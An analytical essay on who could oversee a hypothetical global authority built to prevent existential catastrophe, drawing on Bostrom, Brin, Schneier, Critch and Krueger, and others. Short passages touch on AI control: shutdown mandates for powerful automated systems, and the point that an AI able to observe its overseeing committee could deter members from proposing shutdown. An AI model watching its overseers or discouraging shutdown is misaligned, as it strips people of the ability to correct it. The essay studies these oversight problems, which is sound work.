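# Who should be able to watch a global authority that prevents existential dangers

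## What a global controller would be, and who might watch it

A global controller is an authority, human or artificial, with the power to stop any person or state from causing an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. No such authority exists. The idea interests philosophers and computer scientists because some future technology might let a small group, or even one person, cause such a catastrophe, and no existing police force or treaty body could reliably prevent it. To prevent one, a controller would need extensive surveillance and the power to overrule governments, which would make the controller itself dangerous. One proposed safeguard is public oversight, or scrutiny by people who hold no office in the authority. Critics reply that full openness would spread dangerous knowledge or slow the authority down when it most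 needs to act quickly.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for something like a global controller comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of gray. No one has yet drawn a black ball, which is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one more through luck than care.

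His example is the atomic bomb. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. But in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, nobody knew that a bomb would be hard to build. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Nor could a government have explained a ban on nuclear physics to its citizens. So a strong authority would have its best excuse for secrecy in the case where it is most needed.

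The hypothesis is roughly that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few people (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

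"Devastation" here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wanted a level of harm that might outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. The threshold is well below existential catastrophe, so an authority built to his specification would have a wider remit than a global controller as defined above.

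He sorts the dangers into four types:

- Type 1, "easy nukes": a weapon so destructive and so easy to use that the few people with apocalyptic motives are enough.
- Type 2a, "safe first strike": powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it.
- Type 2b, "worse global warming": a great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up.
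- Type 0, "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning users set off the disaster by accident.

Halting all technological development to prevent these dangers would, in Bostrom's view, itself be an existential catastrophe, and slowing only the dangerous branches would delay the dangers without removing them. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many willing users a future weapon would need. It could be one or thousands. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, halving is a step of about 0.3. If the number needed could lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, that step covers only a tenth to a twentieth of the possibilities. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind dying, and censorship fails once someone else rediscovers the idea.

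That leaves policing good enough to stop any individual preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to defect. Some dangers require both. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would leave everyone else exposed. Bostrom claims the combination would stabilize most vulnerabilities. It would not obviously help with Type 0, where even a perfectly coordinated world would choose to go ahead with the technology.

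He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen named the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to turn up, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen treats the two as ends of a continuum and points out that the vulnerable-world claim can't be tested in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. Anyone deciding how much power to give a controller has to do so without knowing where on that continuum the world lies.

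### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison design in which one guard can observe every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones and continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation.

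Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. Because the figure is conditional and he gives no breakdown, it is more useful as a threshold of affordability than as an estimate of the system's actual cost.

The vignette has one sentence on who watches the officers: AI mechanisms and human overseers "closely monitor all the actions of the freedom officers to prevent abuse". Bostrom doesn't say who employs those overseers, whether anyone outside the system hears what they find, or who watches the people who write the officers' instructions. In a footnote, he suggests that panels of 100 random citizens could screen suspicious footage, but they would be watching the public, not the officers. Elsewhere he mentions a standby version that stays mostly unused, and "structured transparency", in which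 several independent parties must consent before the system runs and each decision-maker learns only what she needs.

He does not recommend building it. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in favor that others may outweigh, and he gives no overall verdict. By his own account he says almost nothing about the downsides, but he names some. Surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and a world government that fell to a pernicious ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way.

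The specification doesn't require legitimacy either. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose stabilization on everyone else. His argument for a controller therefore gives no reason to oversee it.

Nielsen is more hopeful about the design. He asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning a regime that comes with very strong guarantees that it will suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He observes that most existing surveillance regimes developed with little external oversight of their design or operation, and he finds this encouraging because it means designers have barely explored the alternatives. He may be right, but the lack of oversight could also mean that the people who build such systems prefer to keep outsiders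 from examining them.

### Singletons and more modest systems

In an earlier note, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom called the most extreme version of centralized power a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world government, whether a democratic republic or a dictatorship, but it could also be a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it.

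A global controller would be close to a singleton but would not have to be one. It must be able to overrule any state on existential dangers, but it need not levy taxes or draw borders, and Bostrom notes that the vulnerable-world argument does not require a power to make states cooperate on other matters. A body this strong might not stay this narrow, however. Scope creep, the gradual use of a power for purposes beyond the one that justified it, is among the main reasons for wanting someone to watch the controller.

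The other main reason is the loss of outside correction. When a country goes bad today, rivals overtake it, people emigrate, foreign ideas enter and more successful neighbors serve as models for reform. Bostrom points out that none of these pressures would act on a bad singleton, which might also use surveillance to make itself permanently stable. Any correction would have to come from the people living under it.

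*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes a more modest kind of body, an "existential safety system". It defines this as a somewhat autonomous organizational unit, made of people, automated tools or both, that exists and operates mainly to protect global public safety at a scale relevant to existential risk. Certain present-day government agencies might already qualify. The paper gives four sample mandates, which are monitoring the world's manufacturing capacity, forecasting hazardous technology, predicting conflicts between powerful entities, and helping to issue shutdown commands to powerful automated systems. The first three end in a warning to human authorities, and only the fourth involves stopping anything.

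Even these milder bodies raise the problem of oversight. A system able to monitor global safety could do serious harm in the wrong hands, so Critch and Krueger expect strong pressure to give a geopolitically diverse group a share in governing it. If nobody can resolve that pressure, the system may never exist. On this view, oversight is needed partly because the parties who would have to agree to the system would refuse without it.

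### What it means to hold an authority to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens wrote about the European Union, but his definition of accountability applies well to other institutions. Under it, an official or organization is accountable if it must tell some particular audience, which he calls a forum, what it did and why. The forum can question those answers and judge them, and the official or organization may face consequences.

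Oversight can lack disclosure, questioning or the possibility of consequences. An agency that posts its files online discloses information, but Bovens does not count this as accountability because no particular forum has to examine the files. Ombudsmen can question officials and often secure redress, but in many countries they cannot punish anyone. Bovens distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information by the possibility of consequences, formal or informal, and he doubts that public panels always meet this test.

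Accountability also differs from control, which includes orders given in advance. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes accountability as basically happening after the fact. A global controller's officials could answer afterwards for a wrongful arrest or for spying on a dissident, but not for an extinction they failed to prevent, because nobody would be left to ask. And if they had made themselves supreme, no forum could impose consequences on them. Some checks would therefore have to work before or while the controller acts.

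Who is entitled to judge the controller is a separate dispute. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes a participation model, in which the people affected by power hold it to account, from a delegation model, in which those who entrusted the power do. These are largely the same people in a working democracy, but with a global controller they could be different groups, because governments would presumably sign the founding treaty while everyone alive would live with the results.

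### The possible watchers

Six candidates for watching a global controller come up repeatedly. Insiders, such as internal auditors and staff who report wrongdoing, know the most but also risk the most by speaking. For artificial controllers, Critch and Krueger add that a committee overseeing a powerful AI system needs somewhere to talk that the system cannot observe. Otherwise, a member who suspects a fault may hesitate to propose shutting it down.

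Courts and legislatures can compel answers and impose formal consequences based on them, but the strong courts and legislatures belong to individual states. Member states acting together would have real power as the controller's founders and funders. Critch and Krueger argue that adding a second group to the governing body gives global safety a second advocate, but concede that extra members can also make coordination harder and responsibility less clear.

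Expert inspectors have the clearest precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies compliance with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and to the equivalent body for chemical weapons. Those inspectors check states on behalf of a treaty, whereas inspectors of a global controller would have to check the treaty's own enforcer.

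Citizens chosen by lot, like jurors, would have no career inside the authority to protect, but they would depend on someone else to brief them. The last candidate is the whole public. A forum essay on *The Transparent Society* describes the society of universal surveillance that the writer David Brin imagined in 1998, where the people who run the cameras are as visible as everyone else. Under Brin's principle of reciprocal transparency, anyone who can watch the public must be equally open to being watched by it.

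A charter could combine several of these. But Bovens warns of a "problem of many eyes", in which courts, auditors, professional peers and the press want different information and apply different standards, so an official who satisfies one may not satisfy another.

### Three questions hidden in "transparency"

Disputes over openness often confuse three questions: who may watch the authority, what they may see and when, and who may stop it. A controller could publish the number of people it detained last year but withhold the dangerous recipe they were following. It could also keep an operation secret while it runs and release the record after a fixed time, which is known as delayed disclosure. Both policies leave open who may stop an operation.

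Some proposals do separate the power to watch from the power to stop. A LessWrong post nominates Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor who leaked surveillance secrets, to run a global monitoring agency. The agency would make its audits, algorithms and failures public, but an international tribunal would decide when a finding may go to the police. Critch and Krueger raise the idea of letting each member of a diverse committee start a shutdown of an AI system, which would give a handful of people the power to stop it whether or not anyone else can see what it is doing.

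Seeing and stopping are still partly linked. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an international body that would monitor highly capable AI systems without regulating them, but acknowledges that the most telling signals are accessible only through regulation or data-sharing agreements. A watcher who cannot compel anything may see only what the watched party chooses to show.

### Why the evidence is indirect

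No institution today has powers close to those of a global controller. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), a paper on looking for alien technology, discusses who would answer a signal on Earth's behalf and finds no political structure for deciding such questions. It says the United Nations has proved largely powerless in global crises because its members cannot agree. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise judges current global mechanisms insufficient for the major risks from AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable, and how to avoid locking in authoritarian rule while doing so.

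Nobody can compare a well-watched global controller with a badly watched one, so the evidence has to come from related sources. Philosophical argument can show what a rule of openness commits its supporters to, but it cannot predict how officials would behave under the rule. Arithmetic and formal models do predict behavior, using assumed numbers and motives. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a design reveals only what it should, but they cannot prove whether a powerful institution would install it. Field experiments measure how public monitoring affects ordinary officials, whose mistakes are mostly recoverable. Secret agencies, weapons inspectorates and AI laboratories are more like a global controller, though each still has governments, rivals or courts outside it. Draft charters for protective authorities, which go back to 1946, record what their drafters were willing to put in writing,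 which differs from what a working authority would tolerate.

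## Philosophical arguments for letting everyone watch

Arguments for public oversight start from Bostrom's point that a global authority would have no rivals to correct it and that people could not emigrate to escape it. People would therefore have to find another way to restrain it.

### Why a controller needs more watching than a state

The economist Bryan Caplan has written about what the loss of rivals would mean. In highlights from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", posted on Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan gives the outside world much of the credit, because new leaders could see that freer countries were doing better. His argument about world government goes roughly like this:

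1. Totalitarian regimes have tended to soften when the leader died and the successors could compare their country with freer ones.
2. Under a single world regime, there would be no freer country to compare with.
3. So a totalitarian world regime could last much longer than the earlier ones did.

The first premise rests on very few cases. The second is true of a full world government but less clearly true of a controller that leaves taxes, schools and newspapers to separate states, since some of those states would presumably stay freer than others. The argument gets stronger as the controller gains powers, so such growth is one of the first things a watcher should look for.

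Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more, though he admits that this involves guesswork. He warns that people who want a world government to handle catastrophic risks could help bring about something worse. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, calls lasting totalitarian rule "a tall order", because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. But the founders of a global authority would already have gained much of the dominance that the first step requires.

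In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. He also thinks voter ignorance would be worse under a world government than in national democracies. He offers both as arguments against world government, but the second is also a problem for public oversight. If voters know little about their own government and would know even less about a global one, they may not be very good at watching it.

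People would also compete to run the controller. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter on protecting civilization from dangerous technologies, treats this as a problem of adverse selection. The more power is on offer, the harder people will compete for it, and the less likely it is that all of them mean well. Good people who reach the top become targets for those who want to replace or extort them. This is plausible, but it is also true of presidents and police chiefs, and the chapter gives no evidence on how quickly the danger grows with the amount of power.

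The economist Robin Hanson argues that a world power would be a single point of failure. If one of today's states destroyed itself, others could take its place, but the suicide of a world government could end civilization. Hanson's best guess is that the temptation to create such a power is the "Great Filter", his name for whatever stops life from spreading between the stars. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that war between states is the main cause of mass suicide, and that ending war requires a world government. They could both be right, because a world government might make disasters rarer but its own failure much harder to survive.

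Caplan, Hanson and Foresight all argue against concentrating power in this way. Someone who thinks a vulnerable world needs a controller anyway can use their arguments to show that somebody should watch it, but needs another premise to show that everybody should. Adverse selection is one such premise. A small committee that could unseat the controller would itself be worth capturing, so people would try to bribe, threaten or infiltrate it. It would be much harder to do that to several billion people without anyone noticing.

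### Bentham's visitors and Brin's two cities

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham faced a small version of this problem with the panopticon, the prison that gave Bostrom's system its name. Scientific American's *Big Brother Sees All in the Technological Fishbowl* recounts that from 1785 he spent decades, and much of his own fortune, promoting it. He also had to explain who would watch the jailer, and in his letters on the design he proposed opening the doors to the public so that anyone curious could see how the jailer ran the prison.

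Bentham's reasoning was probably that people behave better when someone might be watching, and inspectors are people, so someone should watch them too. The public doesn't need watchers of its own because visitors have no power over the prisoners that they could abuse. A visitor who saw cruelty in Bentham's prison could tell a magistrate, a newspaper or a member of Parliament, and Parliament could overrule the inspector. But there might be nobody above a global controller who could act on a visitor's complaint.

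Brin's reciprocal transparency would replace the visits with permanent access. *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his 1998 book, describes two cities of the near future. Both have cameras on every lamppost and almost no street crime. In one, the cameras send their images to police headquarters, where officers scan for offenses against public order, or perhaps against an established way of thinking. In the other, anyone can view any camera on a wristwatch screen. A woman walking home checks around the next corner, and an officer arrests a teenage shoplifter very carefully because she knows strangers are watching. This city bans cameras from some indoor places, but not from police headquarters. Citizens can even watch the camera control room to make sure the agents on duty are looking only for crime.

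Brin's argument for the second city has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can stop surveillance. Cameras get smaller and cheaper every year, and the powerful will have them whether or not the law allows it.
2. Laws about who may look will therefore blind only ordinary people.
3. Criticism is the only known antidote to error, and leaders hate it, so they will get enough of it only if other people can see what they do.
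4. So everyone should be able to look, especially at the people in charge.

Brin supports the first premise, which is a forecast, with the rapid spread of cameras in Britain. He also cites a report that crime near the cameras in King's Lynn fell to one seventieth of its former level. Such a drop might explain why towns bought cameras, but it does not prove that no law could restrain them. Brin hardly needs the premise in the case of a global controller, though, because the controller's founders would deliberately give it surveillance powers.

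In *On Surveillance and Privacy*, Brin (2010) says he has spent a decade asking critics to name a time when restricting information kept elites blind for long, and that nobody has given him a major example. This history could also count against him, because elites who have resisted being blinded may resist being watched too. He answers that Western societies have sometimes forced elites to accept being watched, for example through freedom of information laws and open-meeting rules.

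However, Brin himself says that rules were not enough to keep countries free. In the book's first chapter, he notes that nearly every new nation in Latin America copied the checks and balances of the United States in the early nineteenth century, and that none of them stayed consistently free. He thinks the checks worked in North America because a popular culture of suspicion toward authority supported them. If he is right, a charter that let everyone watch a controller's control room would achieve little unless the public was in the habit of watching.

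In a 2016 blog post, Brin offered Estonia as a real version of his second city. The country keeps health, income and benefits records in one database. When an official opens a citizen's record, the citizen learns who did it and can demand to know why. But Brin mentions exceptions for defense matters and ongoing police investigations, and nearly everything a global controller did would fall under one of them. His best example therefore supports letting people see who has looked at their data, but it is little help in deciding whether they should be able to watch an operation against someone making a weapon.

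### Armstrong's list

In a 2013 essay for *Aeon*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong set out the possible practical benefits of total surveillance, including the early detection of lethal pandemics. Recordings could also help the many victims of abuse who stay silent because the abuser is a parent or a boss. An auditor might stumble on the footage, or the victim might produce it years later from a safer position. Armstrong also thought the police could give up some of their powers, because officers would have less reason to search or interrogate people on suspicion if footage settled most questions of guilt.

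Critics replied that Armstrong had not shown how anyone could get these benefits in practice. On the blog Practical Ethics, he suggested that people film everything the police do, that some walk around with cameras that upload continuously, and that governments strengthen freedom of information laws. He wanted cameras in boardrooms too, because the media follow politicians quite closely while corporate power stays anonymous. He also wanted many organizations with different aims to have their own means of surveillance, and almost all recordings to go online, where powerful bodies would find them hard to remove.

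Armstrong's most useful suggestion is to record who reads people's data. He argues that very little information is enough to hurt someone, while helping them takes a lot. An insurer can raise a premium because of a rumor, but a doctor treating a heart condition would want detailed recordings of the past few days or weeks. Secrecy would therefore have to be almost perfect to prevent the harm, and it would also lose the benefit. Armstrong thinks logging the readers is more feasible than keeping them out, because websites already track their visitors. Someone who catches an insurer misusing the data can complain and then sue.

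A global controller would be hard to sue. A log protects people only if officials cannot read data without leaving an entry, and if some court can punish them for what the entries reveal. National courts can punish an insurer, but they could not easily punish a body that can overrule their governments. The controller's charter would therefore have to create a court for the purpose and give control of the log to someone other than the controller. Armstrong also says that, as far as he can tell, no democracy has become totalitarian through mass surveillance. That is only mildly reassuring, because all of those democracies had foreign neighbors and rivals, which a global controller would lack.

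### Watchers that watch each other

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), agree with Brin that top-down surveillance is dangerous, but they don't want everyone to see everything. Their problem is how to detect people making biological or molecular weapons in small laboratories, which requires far closer monitoring than nuclear weapons do. They compare three styles:

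- *Top-down surveillance.* The authorities watch everyone, which in their view tends to lead to abuse.
- *Surveillance plus sousveillance.* The people also watch the authorities ("sousveillance" means watching from below). This is Brin's system, and they think it could hold abuses in check but would destroy privacy.
- *An automatic network with "confinement".* Machines do the watching, and humans learn nothing unless the machines detect something that meets criteria agreed on in advance. The authors prefer this style but expect it to be difficult to build.

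The later Foresight Institute chapter develops the third style into "multipolar active shields". Sensors collect encrypted data about dangerous technologies, software checks the data for signs of an attack, and robots intervene if it finds any. The shield has many parts with different owners, and each part monitors the others as well as the outside world. If one goes rogue, the rest must be able to gather enough force to stop it. The chapter proposes mutual suspicion among the parts so that the system does not depend on any one of them being incorruptible.

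Under the proposal, the public would see the shield's design but not its live data. Developers would publish the code, simulate the rules and test them. Then all the parties would switch on their parts at the same time, so that nobody gained an advantage by going first. Every machine that can kill would also carry a recorder, and the footage would become public after a delay. The delay could be twenty years at first, with the aim of negotiating it down to five. By then it might be too late to punish anyone, but the argument is that the principle is still worth establishing.

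They acknowledge that if one part of the shield attacked somebody, the others could see it happen, but they might not notice if it leaked private information. They have no simple answer to the danger that a state would deploy its part early or strike first. They also admit to a great fear that the shield would amount to a permanent military takeover. Peterson and colleagues had already described the finished system as an effective monopoly of force, which makes it a global controller with many parts.

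Mutual watching would keep a corrupt operator in one place from taking over the whole system, but it does less to prevent failures that the parts share. If every part ran the same published code, one undiscovered bug could affect them all, and if most of the owners colluded, the honest ones would lack the force to stop them.

### Those who bear the risk should judge the measures

The legitimacy argument depends less on how officials would behave. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticize the field that studies existential risk for relying on the moral views of a small and wealthy group. Their case for democratic control comes to this:

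1. Measures against existential risk carry risks of their own, and everyone bears them.
2. Whether those risks are worth taking depends partly on values, and people disagree about values.
3. No small group is entitled to settle that disagreement for everyone else.
4. So deliberative assemblies should consider the measures, and ordinary citizens should approve them.

For the first premise, Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to reassert their authority and conceal how they use it. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers controlled for the size and severity of the disaster. This might be partly because governments used emergency powers when a response was already going badly. Cremer and Kemp also object that the main creators of dangerous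 technologies are often the people who control the surveillance, such as militaries, large technology firms and powerful states. The people watching the feeds from Bostrom's freedom tags, which would record what ordinary citizens do with their hands, might be the ones most able to build a weapon, which is a good reason to watch the controller's staff and sponsors.

Cremer and Kemp add that democracy would produce better decisions. They rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. But everyone in Hong and Page's model agrees on what counts as a better solution, whereas the second premise of the legitimacy argument is that people disagree about this. The model may therefore support using a diverse group to find a hidden flaw in a controller's software, but it gives much less support to letting such a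 group decide how much liberty to trade for safety.

The conclusion is also about approval, which is different from observation. Citizens can't sensibly approve a measure they know nothing about, so the argument requires the controller to disclose its powers, its rules and enough of its record for people to judge it, but not to let them watch its operations live. The argument also leaves out future generations, who are among those with the most at stake but cannot approve anything.

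Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a different doubt about who gets to speak for humanity. When someone declares that humanity must be secured, somebody also has to decide what humanity is and what may be done to protect it. They fear that a powerful group could present its own interests as everyone's, and that a "global security elite" would end up in charge. They do not propose public oversight as the remedy, and their worry applies to it too. In practice, the people watching a controller would be those with free time, a good internet connection and fluency in its officials' language. A rule that let everyone watch could leave much of the world represented by volunteers from a few rich countries.

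### Whether equal sight gives equal power

In the best-known criticism of Brin, *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that mutual disclosure cannot balance an already unequal relationship. A police officer who learns someone's name can search databases, create a record or put the person on a watch list. The person gains nothing comparable by learning the officer's name.

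Schneier suggests thinking of existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth. As an invented example, let a citizen's power be 1 and an officer's be 3. If each has 2 units of information about the other, that information is worth 2 to the citizen and 8 to the officer. If both then disclose twice as much, the values rise to 4 and 64, so equal disclosure has increased the officer's advantage from four times to sixteen. The exponent is only a metaphor, and nobody has measured it, but it shows why letting everyone see each other could be bad for the weaker side.

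Schneier still wants people to watch the government. He would put cameras on police officers and in rooms where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and he thinks that forcing officials to be open reduces their power over the public. His main example is Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. A detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the session on an MP3 player. After Crespo's lawyers produced the recording, prosecutors offered him seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges. The recording mattered because a court could hear it and a prosecutor was willing to charge a detective.

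Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replies that the exponent also applies to secrets, so a powerful person gains even more from being hidden. He thinks free societies dealt with unequal power by setting elites against each other, such as regulators against companies and unions against managers. Ordinary people can also raise their exponent by pooling their influence in campaigning organizations. He asks who would decide which people count as a dangerous elite if only elites were watched, since elites would presumably make that decision and exempt themselves.

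That last point is a strong one against Schneier's one-way openness in society at large, where power is spread around and hard to identify. It is weaker against one-way openness for a global controller, because a charter could list the offices that the public may watch. Brin's point about rival elites describes how open societies work now, but a controller would have no equal on the questions that matter most. A charter would have to create the rivals inside the institution, which is the aim of the Foresight paper.

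Three other objections don't depend on Schneier's exponent. McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, points out that some corruption survives even when everyone can find out about it. Campaign contributions buy sugar import quotas, but each voter loses too little to vote differently. Scope creep could survive in the same way if each new power did most people almost no harm. A reader of Brin's blog objected that the public tends to look at trivial things, such as who is sleeping with whom. The Foresight Institute text adds that equal access to footage doesn't make it equally easy to analyze. A controller with the best software could learn far more from the world's cameras than the people watching the controller could.

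### Privacy and conformity

Even if mutual watching restrained a controller, it might make life worse in other ways. In *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, Schneier (2018) argues that people who fear reprisal stop experimenting. He cites a 2013 study by the writers' organization PEN, in which American writers reported limiting what they looked up because they thought the government might be watching. Many social changes began with people privately doing things that their neighbors condemned. Letting everyone use the cameras would allow those neighbors to watch too, and if nobody can do such things unseen, society may never discover that some of them are harmless.

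Armstrong accepts the danger in his Practical Ethics post. He says people will have to become more tolerant of each other's eccentricities to avoid "mindless conformity", and admits that this is a tall order. He also wants legislators to repeal some criminal laws, so that surveillance would expose fewer people to punishment. Neither change would come automatically with the cameras, and an intolerant majority might use the cameras long before its attitudes changed.

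Brin thinks openness would protect privacy. In his reply to Schneier, he compares society to a restaurant. Diners could easily eavesdrop on the next table, but they mostly don't, because the people there would catch them. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a snoop could listen through the paper unnoticed. Lee (2008) criticized the book in *Transparency Isn't A Substitute For Privacy*, and Brin replied in the comments that an open society would define privacy more narrowly but would be better able to defend what was left.

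The restaurant analogy works only when the person being watched can see the watcher. Someone viewing a street camera from another continent is more like the snoop behind the screen, unless the system tells people who has been looking at them, as Armstrong proposes. The analogy is also a weak answer to Schneier's worry about conformity, because even if diners don't stare at each other, most still behave the way people are expected to behave in restaurants.

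Schneier's one-way openness would avoid much of this trouble by exposing only officials, but it would be hard to achieve for a global controller, because much of a freedom officer's work would be watching people. To judge whether an officer was right to send a drone to someone's house, the public would need to see what the officer saw, which might be a stranger's kitchen or bedroom. Brin's open control room has the same problem, because anyone who can watch the agents up close can also see their screens.

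## Philosophical arguments for limiting what the public sees

There are reasons besides privacy to keep some of a controller's work secret. Publishing that work could spread the weapons the controller is supposed to stop, or warn the people who plan to use them. And if the controller were an AI far more capable than any human, people might see everything it did and still be unable to tell whether it was right.

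### Knowledge that is dangerous to share

Suppose a controller closes a laboratory and people ask why. An honest answer might teach the world how to make whatever the laboratory was making. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when it could cause harm or help someone to cause it. Three of his many types matter most to a controller:

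- *Data hazard.* Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, help someone do harm.
- *Idea hazard.* A general idea is enough, because a capable developer can work out the details. Sometimes it helps just to learn that a thing is possible.
- *Attention hazard.* The information is already public, but talking about it tells people that it is worth pursuing. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options, and a warning narrows the search.

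A controller could avoid the data hazard by blacking out the recipe. The idea and attention hazards are harder to avoid, because people can infer from the closure itself that this kind of laboratory can make something dangerous. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary may conclude that a hidden idea must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom doesn't try to weigh these harms against the benefits of openness, so a controller could use his list to check for hazards before publishing, but not to decide how often to refuse to publish.

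A secret is also more likely to get out when more people know it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take a step that affects all the others. If each relies only on her own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, because one person who overrates the benefits is enough. Suppose twenty people could each publish a recipe that should stay secret, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. With a hundred people it is over 99 percent. If everyone could read a controller's files, the group would be all of humanity.

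The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. This would help a corrupt controller, because an employee who exposes an abuse is also acting alone. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. Another, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the problem shrinks when people allow for their own fallibility. That is reassuring about a small and careful staff, but not about billions of readers, some of whom would be careless or ill-intentioned. The curse is also a better argument against publishing recipes than against reporting crimes, because a court can dismiss a mistaken complaint, but nobody can take back a published recipe.

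Even justified secrecy may not last. Bostrom imagines that atomic bombs are easy to make and that the government has banned physicists from their own field. The physicists would try to guess why, and some would guess correctly. An opponent of the ban might publish the answer to prove that the ban was useless. Others could also rediscover the idea, so Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best. The argument from dangerous knowledge therefore mostly supports secrecy as a way to buy time.

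### The hydrogen bomb in a magazine

In 1979, an American court had to decide how much that time was worth. Howard Morland, an antinuclear activist, had written an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He started with encyclopedia entries, two of them by members of the original design team, and spent a few months working out what they omitted. The government sued, and Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the article. To his knowledge, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

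Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since nobody can build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and get the bomb sooner. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details in order to debate nuclear policy. His central argument was about what he called the "disparity of risk":

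1. If the court wrongly silences the magazine, people can repair the damage later. They can repeal a bad law, and they can even overthrow a dictator.
2. If the court wrongly allows publication, the result could be thermonuclear annihilation, which nobody can repair.
3. So the court should prevent publication.

The first premise is doubtful for a global controller, which might be the one dictator nobody could overthrow. A controller could invoke the second too easily, because nearly everything it did would relate in some way to annihilation. Warren was ruling on a single article, and the government had to persuade a judge and expected an appeal. Without those limits, the same reasoning could justify hiding almost anything.

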